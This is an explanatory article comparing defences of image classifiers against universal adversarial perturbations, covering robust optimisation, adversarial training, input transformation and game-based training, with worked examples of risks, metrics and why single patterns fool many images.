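# Training image classifiers to resist universal adversarial perturbations: robust optimisation, adversarial training, input transformation and game-based training compared

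## What is a universal perturbation, and what counts as resisting one?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed pattern of changes to pixel values that makes an image classifier err on almost any picture it is added to. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "keyboard" or "street sign". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. "Adversarial" means that someone computed the pattern to cause mistakes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that two groups independently found an effective way to attack neural networks in 2013. Those early attacks used a separate change for each picture. Researchers discovered universal perturbations a few years later and have since tried to make classifiers resist them, mostly by training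 on perturbed pictures or by cleaning pictures before classifying them.

### Pictures, weights and gradients

A computer represents a colour picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet, has 150,528 values. ImageNet is a collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10, the other dataset that recurs in this field, has ten classes and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values.

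A classifier is a function f that takes such a list, x, and returns one score per class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the pixel values and on the function's weights, w, which are often millions of adjustable numbers. A last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Training requires a measure of how wrong a prediction is, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

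L = −log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class y. The loss is about 0.1 when p(y) is 0.9, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01, and it grows without limit as p(y) approaches 0.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up a little. Training keeps the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights, moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to find which pixel values to raise and which to lower so that the loss grows. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes repeated steps of this sort as the most widely adopted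 way to make adversarial images. In one version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker clips the result after every step so that the total change stays within a limit.

### One pattern per picture, or one for all

Without some limit the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could simply swap the picture for another. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε in the maximum norm. If δ is the list of changes, the rule is

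‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Every pixel value may change at once, but none by more than ε. This limit appears in papers as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, which all mean the same thing.

A per-image perturbation is a δ computed separately for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single δ for all of them, chosen without knowing which picture it will meet. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, write the difference as two kinds of risk, where E stands for the average over pictures and their true labels:

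per-image risk = E [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

universal risk = max over δ of E [ L(x + δ, y) ]

The two lines differ only in the order of "average" and "max". In the first, the attacker picks a pattern after seeing each picture, while in the second the attacker must pick one pattern in advance and use it on every picture. At the same budget, the universal risk cannot exceed the per-image risk, because a per-image attacker can use the same pattern every time.

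Universal attacks tend to need bigger budgets than per-image attacks. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note that on ImageNet a per-image budget of 2 is often enough to do considerable damage to an ordinary classifier, while earlier work on universal perturbations used 10. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, give 10/255 as a popular choice.

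A budget of 8/255 is 3.1% of the range from black to full brightness, so a mid-grey value of 128 can move to anything between 120 and 136. A budget of 10/255 is 3.9% of the range and allows values between 118 and 138. Changes of this size are easy to miss in a busy photograph, but may show as faint mottling on a clear sky or a plain wall. The discoverers of universal perturbations called theirs only "quasi-imperceptible", and according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), people can often slightly perceive a 4% distortion.

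### The 2017 discovery

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues asked in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, presented at CVPR 2017) whether a single small pattern could fool a network on nearly all natural images. They took 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, about ten per class, and started from a blank pattern. Whenever the pattern failed to change the network's label for a picture, they computed the smallest additional change that would do so, added it to the pattern and trimmed the result to stay within a size limit. They cycled through the pictures until the pattern fooled as many as they wanted.

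On 50,000 pictures not used to compute it, the pattern with ε = 10 changed the predicted label 77.8% to 93.7% of the time, depending on which of six networks it was made for. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a pattern computed for GoogLeNet, one of the six, from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, still changed the label on more than 30% of the unseen pictures. They also compared universal and random perturbations on CaffeNet, another of the six, measuring size by Euclidean length instead of the largest single change. The universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, and random patterns changed about 10%. When they retrained a network against universal perturbations, its resistance improved only mildly.

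A universal perturbation saves the attacker work during an attack because, once the pattern exists, the attacker only has to add it to each picture, as Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues point out in their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Shafahi and colleagues mention attackers who cannot compute a new perturbation during an attack, or who will choose their target later in the field.

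The pattern may also work on a network other than the one it was made for. In the 2017 experiments, a pattern made on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks, though one made on GoogLeNet changed only 39% to 46%. Later attacks transfer better. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), a pattern made on the older network AlexNet changed 68.2% of labels on VGG-16, compared with 39.2% for the 2017 method in the same test. Transfer matters most to an attacker who does not know which model is the target. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of someone who attaches a patch to roadside infrastructure without knowing which model the passing cars run.

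### A universal perturbation on a camera lens

The pattern can also be applied physically, without editing an image file. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed six small dots on transparent film with an office laser printer and stuck the film over a camera lens. Each dot appeared in the image as a faint translucent blur that an unsuspecting viewer might take for dust. The sticker is universal because it adds the same blurs to everything the camera records.

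The dots were positioned and coloured so that ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, would mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse. Of 1,000 video frames of a real keyboard, filmed from various angles and distances, the network labelled 548 "mouse" and 271 "keyboard". Across five such pairings of object and target, the attack produced the intended wrong label in about 52% of frames, and the network labelled 27% correctly.

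Li and colleagues tuned each sticker to a single class of object, whereas the 2017 patterns were meant for pictures of every class. Also unlike in the standard setting, no ε limits how much a pixel can change. A pixel under a dot moves part of the way towards the dot's colour, however large that change is. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) applied the idea to the objects themselves, using stickers that go in the same place on every street sign.

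### Four ways to count the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under universal attack is the share it labels correctly after the universal perturbation is added to them. Shafahi and colleagues measured both for an undefended network on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 95.2%. Under their stronger universal perturbations, at ε = 8, its accuracy fell to about 13%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

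Most attack papers report the fooling ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original prediction was correct. For attacks that aim for one particular label, the targeted success rate is the share of images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the chosen class.

It is tempting to read a fooling ratio of 60% as a loss of 60 points of accuracy, but the two can come apart. Take ten images and one universal perturbation:

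| Images | Correct without the pattern | Correct with the pattern | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 to 8 | yes | no | yes |
| 9 | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | no | no | no |

Six labels change, so the fooling ratio is 60%, but accuracy falls by only 40 points, from 80% on clean images to 40% under the universal attack. The difference comes from image 9. It might, for example, show a dog that the classifier had labelled "wolf" until the pattern changed the label to "dog". That adds one changed label to the count but also one correct answer.

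In general, suppose that out of n images a go from right to wrong, b from wrong to right, and c from one wrong label to a different wrong one. Then

fooling ratio = (a + b + c) / n

loss of accuracy = (a − b) / n

and the gap between them is (2b + c) / n. It can never exceed twice the clean error rate, since b and c count only images that were wrong to begin with. For a network with 95% clean accuracy that is 10 points at most. On harder data there is more room: Mummadi and colleagues started from a network with 77.6% clean accuracy on 200 ImageNet classes, where the gap could in principle reach 45 points. If a classifier is perfect on clean images, the fooling ratio always equals 100% minus the accuracy under attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) makes the same point about attack success rates in general. For an imperfect classifier the two figures can still match by coincidence, as they do in the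 table, because one wrong label there becomes right (image 9) and one stays as it was (image 10).

The targeted success rate depends on whether it includes images that already belong to the target class. Suppose the attacker in the example wanted the label "parrot", image 1 really is a parrot, and the classifier labels images 4 to 7 "parrot" after the perturbation. The attack succeeded on four of the nine images from other classes, a rate of 44%. Zhang and colleagues define their "targeted fooling ratio" over all images, which would also count the real parrot and give 50%. The difference is negligible with 1,000 classes in equal numbers, but it can matter with ten.

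### What resisting can mean

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives two common definitions of robustness. Robustness can be measured by how well the classifier performs against perturbations up to a fixed size, or by how large a perturbation must be to succeed. Both definitions also apply to universal perturbations. A classifier is more resistant if a pattern of a given size ε fools it on fewer images, or if fooling it on a given share of images takes a larger ε.

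Mummadi and colleagues used the second definition, and recorded the smallest ε at which they could find a universal perturbation that made the classifier mislabel 75% of images. On CIFAR-10 this was 14.9 for the undefended network and 44.1 for one of their defended networks, whose clean accuracy was about three points lower. A change of 44 levels is 17% of the full range and easy to see, so a defence in this sense may make the attack conspicuous without making it impossible.

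The two definitions can rank classifiers differently. One network might keep 80% accuracy at ε = 8 but lose most of it at 12, while another keeps only 70% at 8 but still has 50% at 20. Which is more resistant depends on how large a perturbation the attacker can use. Neither definition is very informative without the clean accuracy, because a classifier that gives every image the same label has a fooling ratio of zero at any budget.

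All these figures also depend on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, with knowledge of that defence and no restriction beyond the agreed rules, such as the budget. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box category, but it helps to keep the terms apart. Suppose a defender puts a filter in front of a classifier. An attacker who knows all the classifier's weights but computes the pattern as though the filter were absent has made a white-box attack on the classifier, but has not tested the defence. If the defender retrained the network instead, an adaptive attacker would compute a new pattern against the new weights rather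 than reuse the old one.

Carlini and colleagues see very little value in tests against attackers who ignore the defence, since a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. Even an adaptive test, in which the attack is designed around the defence, gives only an upper bound on a classifier's true resistance, because a better attack may exist that nobody has tried. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this bound can be loose by re-testing thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, all designed to resist per-image attacks. The inventors of almost all of them had already run adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues fitted their attacks more carefully to each defence, got past all thirteen, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model.

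## How do robust optimisation, adversarial training, input transformation and the game formulation differ?

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) lists robust optimisation, adversarial training and input transformation as the existing approaches to universal perturbations, and adds training as a two-player game. One defence can fit several of these names, because they refer to different kinds of thing. Robust optimisation is the mathematical problem of finding the weights that do best under the worst allowed perturbation. Adversarial training is a procedure that solves this problem approximately by recomputing perturbations as the classifier learns. Input transformation alters the image before classification and leaves the weights unchanged. The game formulation keeps the objective of robust optimisation but lets each side respond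 to the other's whole history of moves, not only the latest one.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss small on unaltered pictures. Robust optimisation puts an opponent into the formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the version from which many later training methods start:

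min over w of E [ max over δ of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget ε. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

The formula covers every allowed perturbation, so a small value means that none of them does much harm, whereas a defence tuned to one known attack may fail against the next. If the cross-entropy loss on an image stays below log 2 (about 0.69) for every allowed δ, the true class always has more than half of the probability, and no attack within the budget can make the classifier err on that image. But the formula does not provide a way to find such weights or guarantee that they exist. For a deep network, both the inner and the outer problem have many local optima, and a gradient-based search may stop at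 a poor one.

For universal perturbations, the maximum moves outside the average:

min over w of max over δ of E [ L(w, x + δ, y) ]

Both Pérolat and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues set themselves this problem, with the average taken over the training images.

### Three risks and their order

For a classifier whose weights are fixed, the two min-max formulas above contain the per-image risk, with the maximum inside the average, and the universal risk, with the maximum outside it. Mummadi and colleagues compare both with the expected risk, which is the average loss with no attack at all:

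expected risk = E [ L(w, x, y) ]

If the allowed perturbations include the zero pattern, which changes nothing, then

expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ per-image risk

The left-hand inequality holds because the zero pattern gives the expected risk, and the maximum over all patterns must be at least that large. The right-hand inequality holds because a per-image attacker can use the most damaging universal pattern on every image.

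A small example has two images and two patterns, u and v, besides the zero pattern:

| | Loss with no pattern | Loss under u | Loss under v | Worst loss for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Image B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.9 |

The expected risk is 0.1. A universal attacker must use the same perturbation on both images and chooses u, for a risk of 1.1. A per-image attacker uses u on image A and v on image B, for a risk of 1.9. With only two classes, the classifier errs whenever the loss exceeds 0.69, so the universal attacker fools it on one image and the per-image attacker on both.

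With more images, the gap can be much wider. Suppose there are 100 images, and each has its own pattern that raises its loss to 2.0 and leaves the other 99 at 0.1. The per-image risk is 2.0. The universal risk is (2.0 + 99 × 0.1) / 100, or about 0.12, barely above the expected risk.

So a classifier that resists all per-image perturbations within a budget also resists all universal ones within it, but the reverse is false, as the 100 images show. The budget matters in practice because a guarantee against small per-image perturbations does not cover larger universal ones. Shafahi and colleagues considered per-image training on ImageNet impossible at the budgets common for universal attacks.

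### What the stricter aim can cost

Per-image resistance may also reduce clean accuracy more than universal resistance does. Any weights whose per-image risk is below a given threshold also have a universal risk below it, but other weights may meet the threshold only for universal risk. A defender who needs only universal resistance can choose from all of these weights, so the best clean accuracy available is at least as high as under the per-image requirement and may be higher. Training may not find the best weights, but the measured results are consistent with this argument. In one CIFAR-10 comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training, 93.5% after training against a universal perturbation and 87.25% after training against per-image ones.

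Part of the reason may be that resisting per-image perturbations needs a more complicated classifier, which has to separate boxes of side 2ε around the points rather than just the points themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong per-image attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from unaltered images.

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, proved a general trade-off for per-image attacks. The network that minimises the worst-case loss alone has a clean loss at least as high as that of the network that minimises the worst-case loss plus a multiple of the clean loss. The theorem allows the two clean losses to be equal, and their experiment suggests that some of the usual loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. After adversarial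 training on CIFAR-10, they retrained a small network on unaltered images, letting its weights change by no more than 3%. Clean accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, and accuracy under per-image attack stayed at 40.1%.

### Adversarial training as an approximate solution

Adversarial training alternates between the two halves of the min-max problem. For each batch of training images, it computes a perturbation for each image against the current weights, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This update makes the old perturbations out of date, so the next batch gets new ones. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8, starting from a random pattern and taking seven steps of size 2.

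A training step that lowers the loss on the current worst perturbation might raise it on another, so the worst-case loss might not fall. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximately worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead, and found that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

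They also checked whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though an isolated point of much higher loss could still exist. The choice of training attack made a large difference, so describing a network as "adversarially trained" conveys little unless the attack is also named. When they trained with a one-step attack at a large budget, the network resisted only the narrow range of perturbations that this attack produces and had no resistance to PGD.

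The loss also differs from the errors that the defender cares about. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, point out that an attacker who maximises the cross-entropy loss may miss a perturbation that causes an error. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and one perturbation gives the true class just over 0.1% of the probability and every other class 0.1% or less. The loss is about 6.9, but the classifier is still right. A second perturbation gives the true class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises the loss would choose the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error.

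Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such perturbations is not guaranteed to improve resistance. This is compatible with the exact guarantee below a loss of 0.69, because that guarantee covers only images whose worst-case loss is that low. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under their strongest PGD attack, so the guarantee could not have applied to more than half of the images. As a remedy, Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, a difference that is positive exactly when the classifier errs. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy.

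The same procedure is hard to apply directly to universal perturbations. A universal perturbation has to work on images that were not used to compute it, so computing one takes many images and many steps, and the classifier's weights change after every batch. Pérolat and colleagues judged it unfeasible to compute a new perturbation for each batch. Other researchers found alternatives that need less computation, such as sharing one perturbation among a small group of images, or keeping one perturbation throughout training and improving it a little at each step.

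Defenders also often mix clean and perturbed images. Mummadi and colleagues write the resulting objective as

σ × per-image risk + (1 − σ) × expected risk

where σ is between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the training minimises an upper bound on the universal risk, and at σ = 0 it minimises a lower bound. In between, the objective may be on either side of the universal risk. In the two-image example with σ = 0.5 it comes to 1.0, while the universal risk is 1.1. A low value of the mixed objective is therefore no proof of universal resistance, even when the attack used in training is perfect.

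### Altering the image instead of the weights

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, write the defended system as h(g(x)), where g is the transformation and h the classifier. Their transformations included JPEG compression, random cropping, and rounding each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels in place of 256. Each level covers a band of 32 values, so a value shifted by 8 usually stays in its band, and rounding removes the shift. If the values are evenly spread, though, about a quarter of them cross into the next band, and rounding enlarges the change.

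Building a fixed transformation of this kind requires no model of the attacker, no access to the classifier's weights and no min-max optimisation. The finished system still has a universal risk, the maximum over δ of the average loss of h(g(x + δ)), which an informed attacker will try to reach. Guo and colleagues therefore preferred random transformations with no usable gradient, so that the attacker cannot tell which way to change the pixels. In their tests, the attacker knew at most the network's weights and was unaware of the transformation.

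*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes a way around each obstacle. The attacker handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws of the transformation. If the transformation has no usable gradient, the attacker runs it as usual but computes the gradient as though it had left the image unchanged. This works because g(x) is meant to look almost like x. These techniques reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest of the transformations on ImageNet, while an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47%. The two figures come from different datasets and perturbation limits, and both are for per-image attacks. A universal attacker can use the same techniques, since computing a universal pattern already involves averaging gradients over images, but the single pattern has to work on many images, so the attack may not reduce accuracy to 0%.

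### Who moves, and in answer to what

In the game formulation, one player chooses a classifier to minimise a loss, and the other, the attacker, chooses a perturbation to maximise it. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Pérolat and colleagues treat standard adversarial training as an approximate way to play, in which the classifier responds only to the most recent perturbations. In their alternative, fictitious play, the classifier responds to the average of all past perturbations and the attacker responds to the average of all past classifiers.

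The order of moves affects what each side can achieve. The following losses adapt an example by Gao and colleagues:

| | Pattern p | Pattern q |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier F | 1 | 0.5 |
| Classifier G | 0 | 1 |

If the defender commits to a classifier before the attacker moves, the loss is 1, because the attacker answers F with p and G with q. If the attacker commits first, the best choice is q, the defender answers with F, and the loss is 0.5. If both choose at the same time and may choose at random, the defender does best by playing F two-thirds of the time and G one-third, which gives an average loss of two-thirds whichever pattern the attacker uses. Gao and colleagues proved that the loss is always highest when the defender commits first and lowest when the attacker does, with the simultaneous game in between, though the values may coincide. They also showed that adversarial training,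 solved exactly, is the version in which the defender commits first.

Randomness can thus help a defender. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, construct a case with two simple classifiers, each of which is always wrong under a per-image attack. Choosing between them by coin toss lowers the error rate to three-quarters, because the attacker has to choose a perturbation before seeing the result. They also prove that once both sides may randomise, it no longer matters who moves first. The defender needs several classifiers to get this benefit. If there is only one network and the attacker knows its weights, the attacker can choose a perturbation to suit it, however many past perturbations it was trained on.

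### Costs and requirements

Each PGD step requires a gradient computation that takes about as much work as an ordinary training step, so adversarial training with seven PGD steps plus the weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Mummadi and colleagues measured 189 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images) for adversarial training with four PGD steps on CIFAR-10. Their version of fictitious play took 3,840 seconds, but it computed each universal pattern with the slow 2017 method, while Pérolat and colleagues used a simpler gradient method. Neither defence increases the computation needed to run the trained network. Input transformation may need most of its computation when the network is in use. For example, Guo and colleagues' cropping defence averaged the network's predictions over 30 crops of every picture.

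| | Robust optimisation | Adversarial training | Input transformation | Game with fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender changes | The weights | The weights | The image | The weights |
| When the defender computes perturbations | The problem does not specify | At every weight update, against the current weights | Never for a fixed filter; beforehand for a cleaning network that learns from perturbed images | Once per round, against past classifiers; later rounds reuse them |
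| What the defender must know | The loss and the allowed perturbations | The same, plus labelled images and the weights | For a fixed filter, only how strongly to apply it | The same as for adversarial training, plus the past perturbations |
| Cost in training | Depends on the method of solution | About eight times ordinary training with seven PGD steps | None for a fixed filter | A new universal pattern every round |
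| Cost in use | None | None | From one quick filter to 30 runs of the network | None for one network; a random mixture means storing several |
| What an informed attacker can do | Reach the solved worst case and no more | Compute new perturbations against the new weights | Compute perturbations through the transformation | Attack the final network, or the average of the mixture |

The column for robust optimisation describes an exact solution, which nobody can compute for a large network.

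### Overlapping categories and loose names

Defences often combine these approaches. Guo and colleagues got their best results when they transformed the input images and also trained the network on transformed images, which changes its weights. Combining defences does not always increase resistance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean images, added no resistance to an adversarially trained network.

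Shafahi and colleagues borrow from robust optimisation, describe their problem as a two-player min-max game and call their method universal adversarial training. All three descriptions are correct. Pérolat and colleagues contrast adversarial training with input transformation in their abstract, but their survey of earlier work lists input transformation under adversarial training.

Recent papers also group these defences differently. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) puts adversarial training under "re-training". *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) separates denoisers from input transformations, although a denoiser also alters the image before classification. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) treats "purification", which also removes perturbations from the input,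 as a separate family. The denoising paper calls Mądry and colleagues' training a certifiable defence, but the training does not produce a proof about the finished network.

Gao and colleagues use "universal" in a second sense. They call an attack universal if it works against every network of a given structure, even if it uses a different perturbation for each image.

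## Why does one pattern fool most images, and how much does the attack used change the result?

A computed universal perturbation changes most of a classifier's labels, while a random pattern of the same size changes about one in ten. Some researchers explain the difference by the shape of the boundaries between classes, some by directions that a network's early layers amplify, and others by features of a class within the pattern. These explanations are mostly compatible, but they do not show how much damage the worst pattern does to a given network. Estimates of that damage depend heavily on the attack used. On one undefended CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under universal attack was 43% with a simple optimiser and 13% with better ones.

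### Boundaries that line up

One pattern can fool most images because the decision boundaries near different images face in related directions. A decision boundary is the set of points where a classifier gives two classes the same score, and the smallest change that alters an image's label meets the nearest boundary at a right angle. If the boundaries faced in unrelated directions, a shared pattern could do little better than random noise, which has to be about √d times as long as the smallest perturbation, where d is the number of pixel values. On ImageNet √d is about 390, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the required length of random noise at about 20,000 for most images. Their universal perturbation had a length of only 2,000.

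"Universal adversarial perturbations" (2017) tested whether the perturbations that fool different images share a few directions. It computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label of each of many images, scaled each perturbation to length 1 and collected them in a matrix. The matrix's singular values, which measure how much of its content lies along each of a series of perpendicular directions, fell off quickly, so a small number of directions accounted for most of the perturbations. A random vector of length 2,000 built from the top 100 directions changed nearly 38% of labels on other images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector. The paper's algorithm reached 85% because it searched for a good direction instead of drawing one at random.

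In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues then worked out how much this correlation can explain. They assumed that boundaries are flat near each image, that the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label has length 1, and that all these perturbations lie in a space of m dimensions. Under these assumptions, they proved that some pattern with length of order √m changes most labels when the attacker either adds or subtracts it. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, m is at most 999 and √m is about 32, far below the length of 390 needed with random noise. In deep networks, though, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the bound is too loose to explain why real patterns are so small.

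Their second model adds curvature. A boundary is positively curved along a direction if it bends towards the image in that direction. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from a boundary and moves sideways, parallel to the nearest stretch. It never crosses a flat boundary, but if the boundary is a circle of radius R that encloses the image, it crosses after a distance of √(2R − 1), which is 7 for R = 25 and 3 for R = 5. When the boundaries near most images curve along the same sideways direction, one step in that direction takes most images across.

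They tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. From 100 images, they estimated the directions along which the decision boundaries curve most, and drew random vectors from the space they span. These vectors were one-fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool the network on most images, and they changed the predicted labels of nearly 85% of unseen images. The 2017 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the space of smallest perturbations, which ignore curvature, did not do as well.

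The same space contains many patterns that have little in common. This helps to explain why early attempts at retraining failed, since the network became resistant to some patterns while others still worked. In the 2017 experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the VGG-F network on ten precomputed patterns. A newly computed pattern then changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7% before retraining, but the figure rose to 80.0% after a second round.

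Some measurements suggest that decision boundaries are nearly flat rather than curved. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries of a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For 38 of 81 boundaries, the flat surface accounted for at least 90% of the variation. They also used this near-flatness to build an attack. Leaving out a network's non-linear steps reduces it to a single matrix, from which they calculated one pattern per class without any images or search. These patterns changed 34% to 52% of labels on five ImageNet networks at ε = 10, though the attacker has to know each image's class to pick the right pattern.

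Both findings can be true, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that boundaries are almost flat in most directions. A flat surface can fit such a boundary well and still miss a few strongly curved directions. The more important property may vary between networks, and the two groups studied different networks.

### Directions that early layers amplify

A neural network computes its scores in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for patterns that change an early layer's output as much as possible. They used the layer's Jacobian J, a table of the rates at which each of the layer's outputs changes with each pixel value. A small pattern δ changes the layer's output by approximately Jδ.

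The attack looks for the δ within the budget that makes Jδ largest over a small set of images. It starts with an arbitrary pattern, multiplies it by J, rescales the result, multiplies that by the transpose of J, and repeats. Each round strengthens the directions that the layer amplifies most. Storing J in full for 64 images would take about 30 terabytes, so the program computes only the products.

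With 64 images and ε = 10, the best pattern changed 60% of labels on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50, even though the method uses no labels or class scores. The best patterns came from layers near the input and looked like dense edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these false edges disrupt how the network processes low-level features. A larger disturbance did not always change more labels. On VGG-19, a layer with a largest singular value of 785 produced a pattern that changed 60% of labels, while a later layer with a value of 3,064 produced one that changed 52%. Amplification therefore explains how a small pattern can have a large effect inside the network, but not which disturbances lead to a wrong label. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the approach to patterns that alter only some of the pixels.

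### Features that outweigh the image

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed a network an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded all 1,000 class scores for each input. They then measured how closely the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part. To test this measure, they added pairs of ordinary photographs together. When the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the sum's in 96% of cases.

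In one experiment, adding moderate random noise to a picture left the classifier's scores closely correlated (0.91) with its scores for the original. When the researchers instead added a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion", that correlation dropped to nearly zero, and the scores followed those for the perturbation. They concluded that the perturbation supplies the features and the image behaves like noise, even though a person looking at the combined picture sees almost only the image. The effect was weaker for universal perturbations without a target label. Per-image perturbations resembled noise on their own and produced misleading features only in combination with their image.

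Two findings fit this account. In their 2017 experiments on GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a universal perturbation moved images from many classes to the same few "dominant" labels, which nobody had chosen in advance. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports a drop in entropy across a network's layers. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that universal attacks differ from per-image attacks because a per-image perturbation can be computed to erase a particular edge, while a universal one has to work on unknown images and can only add structure.

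Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied targeted patterns on a ten-class version of ImageNet in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. When magnified, the patterns contained recognisable dog and cat heads, birds and outlines of cars, and the most recognisable patches were also the most effective. The patterns still worked to some extent when shifted, whereas per-image perturbations dropped to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels.

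Park and colleagues then tested how much these patterns have in common with real images of the class. They added a pattern for a randomly chosen class to each training image and labelled the image as that class, so that only the pattern was related to the label. A new network trained on these images classified 23.2% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 74.5% for a network trained with per-image perturbations and 10% for guessing. So the network responds strongly to a universal perturbation, but the perturbation contains only a little of what helps to recognise the class in photographs.

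### Do the explanations conflict?

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connect the geometric account with the one based on features. They found the most strongly curved directions of several networks and moved images along them. On one CIFAR-10 network, a faint diamond pattern raised the "frog" score of almost any image. When they kept only the images' components along the most curved directions, the networks could often still classify them. The flattest directions contributed little. Jetley and colleagues conclude that the curved directions are the features the network uses to recognise a class.

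On this reading, curvature describes the same effect at the decision boundary that Zhang and colleagues see in the scores. They stress that their explanation does not depend on curvature, but their measurements do not contradict the curvature account. The Jacobian account concerns an earlier stage, where the network amplifies the pattern before turning it into scores.

Researchers disagree more sharply about how to defend against these patterns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recommend suppressing the shared curved directions. Jetley and colleagues argue that this must reduce accuracy, because the network relies on those directions. When they shrank images from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which discards some of these directions, AlexNet's clean accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%.

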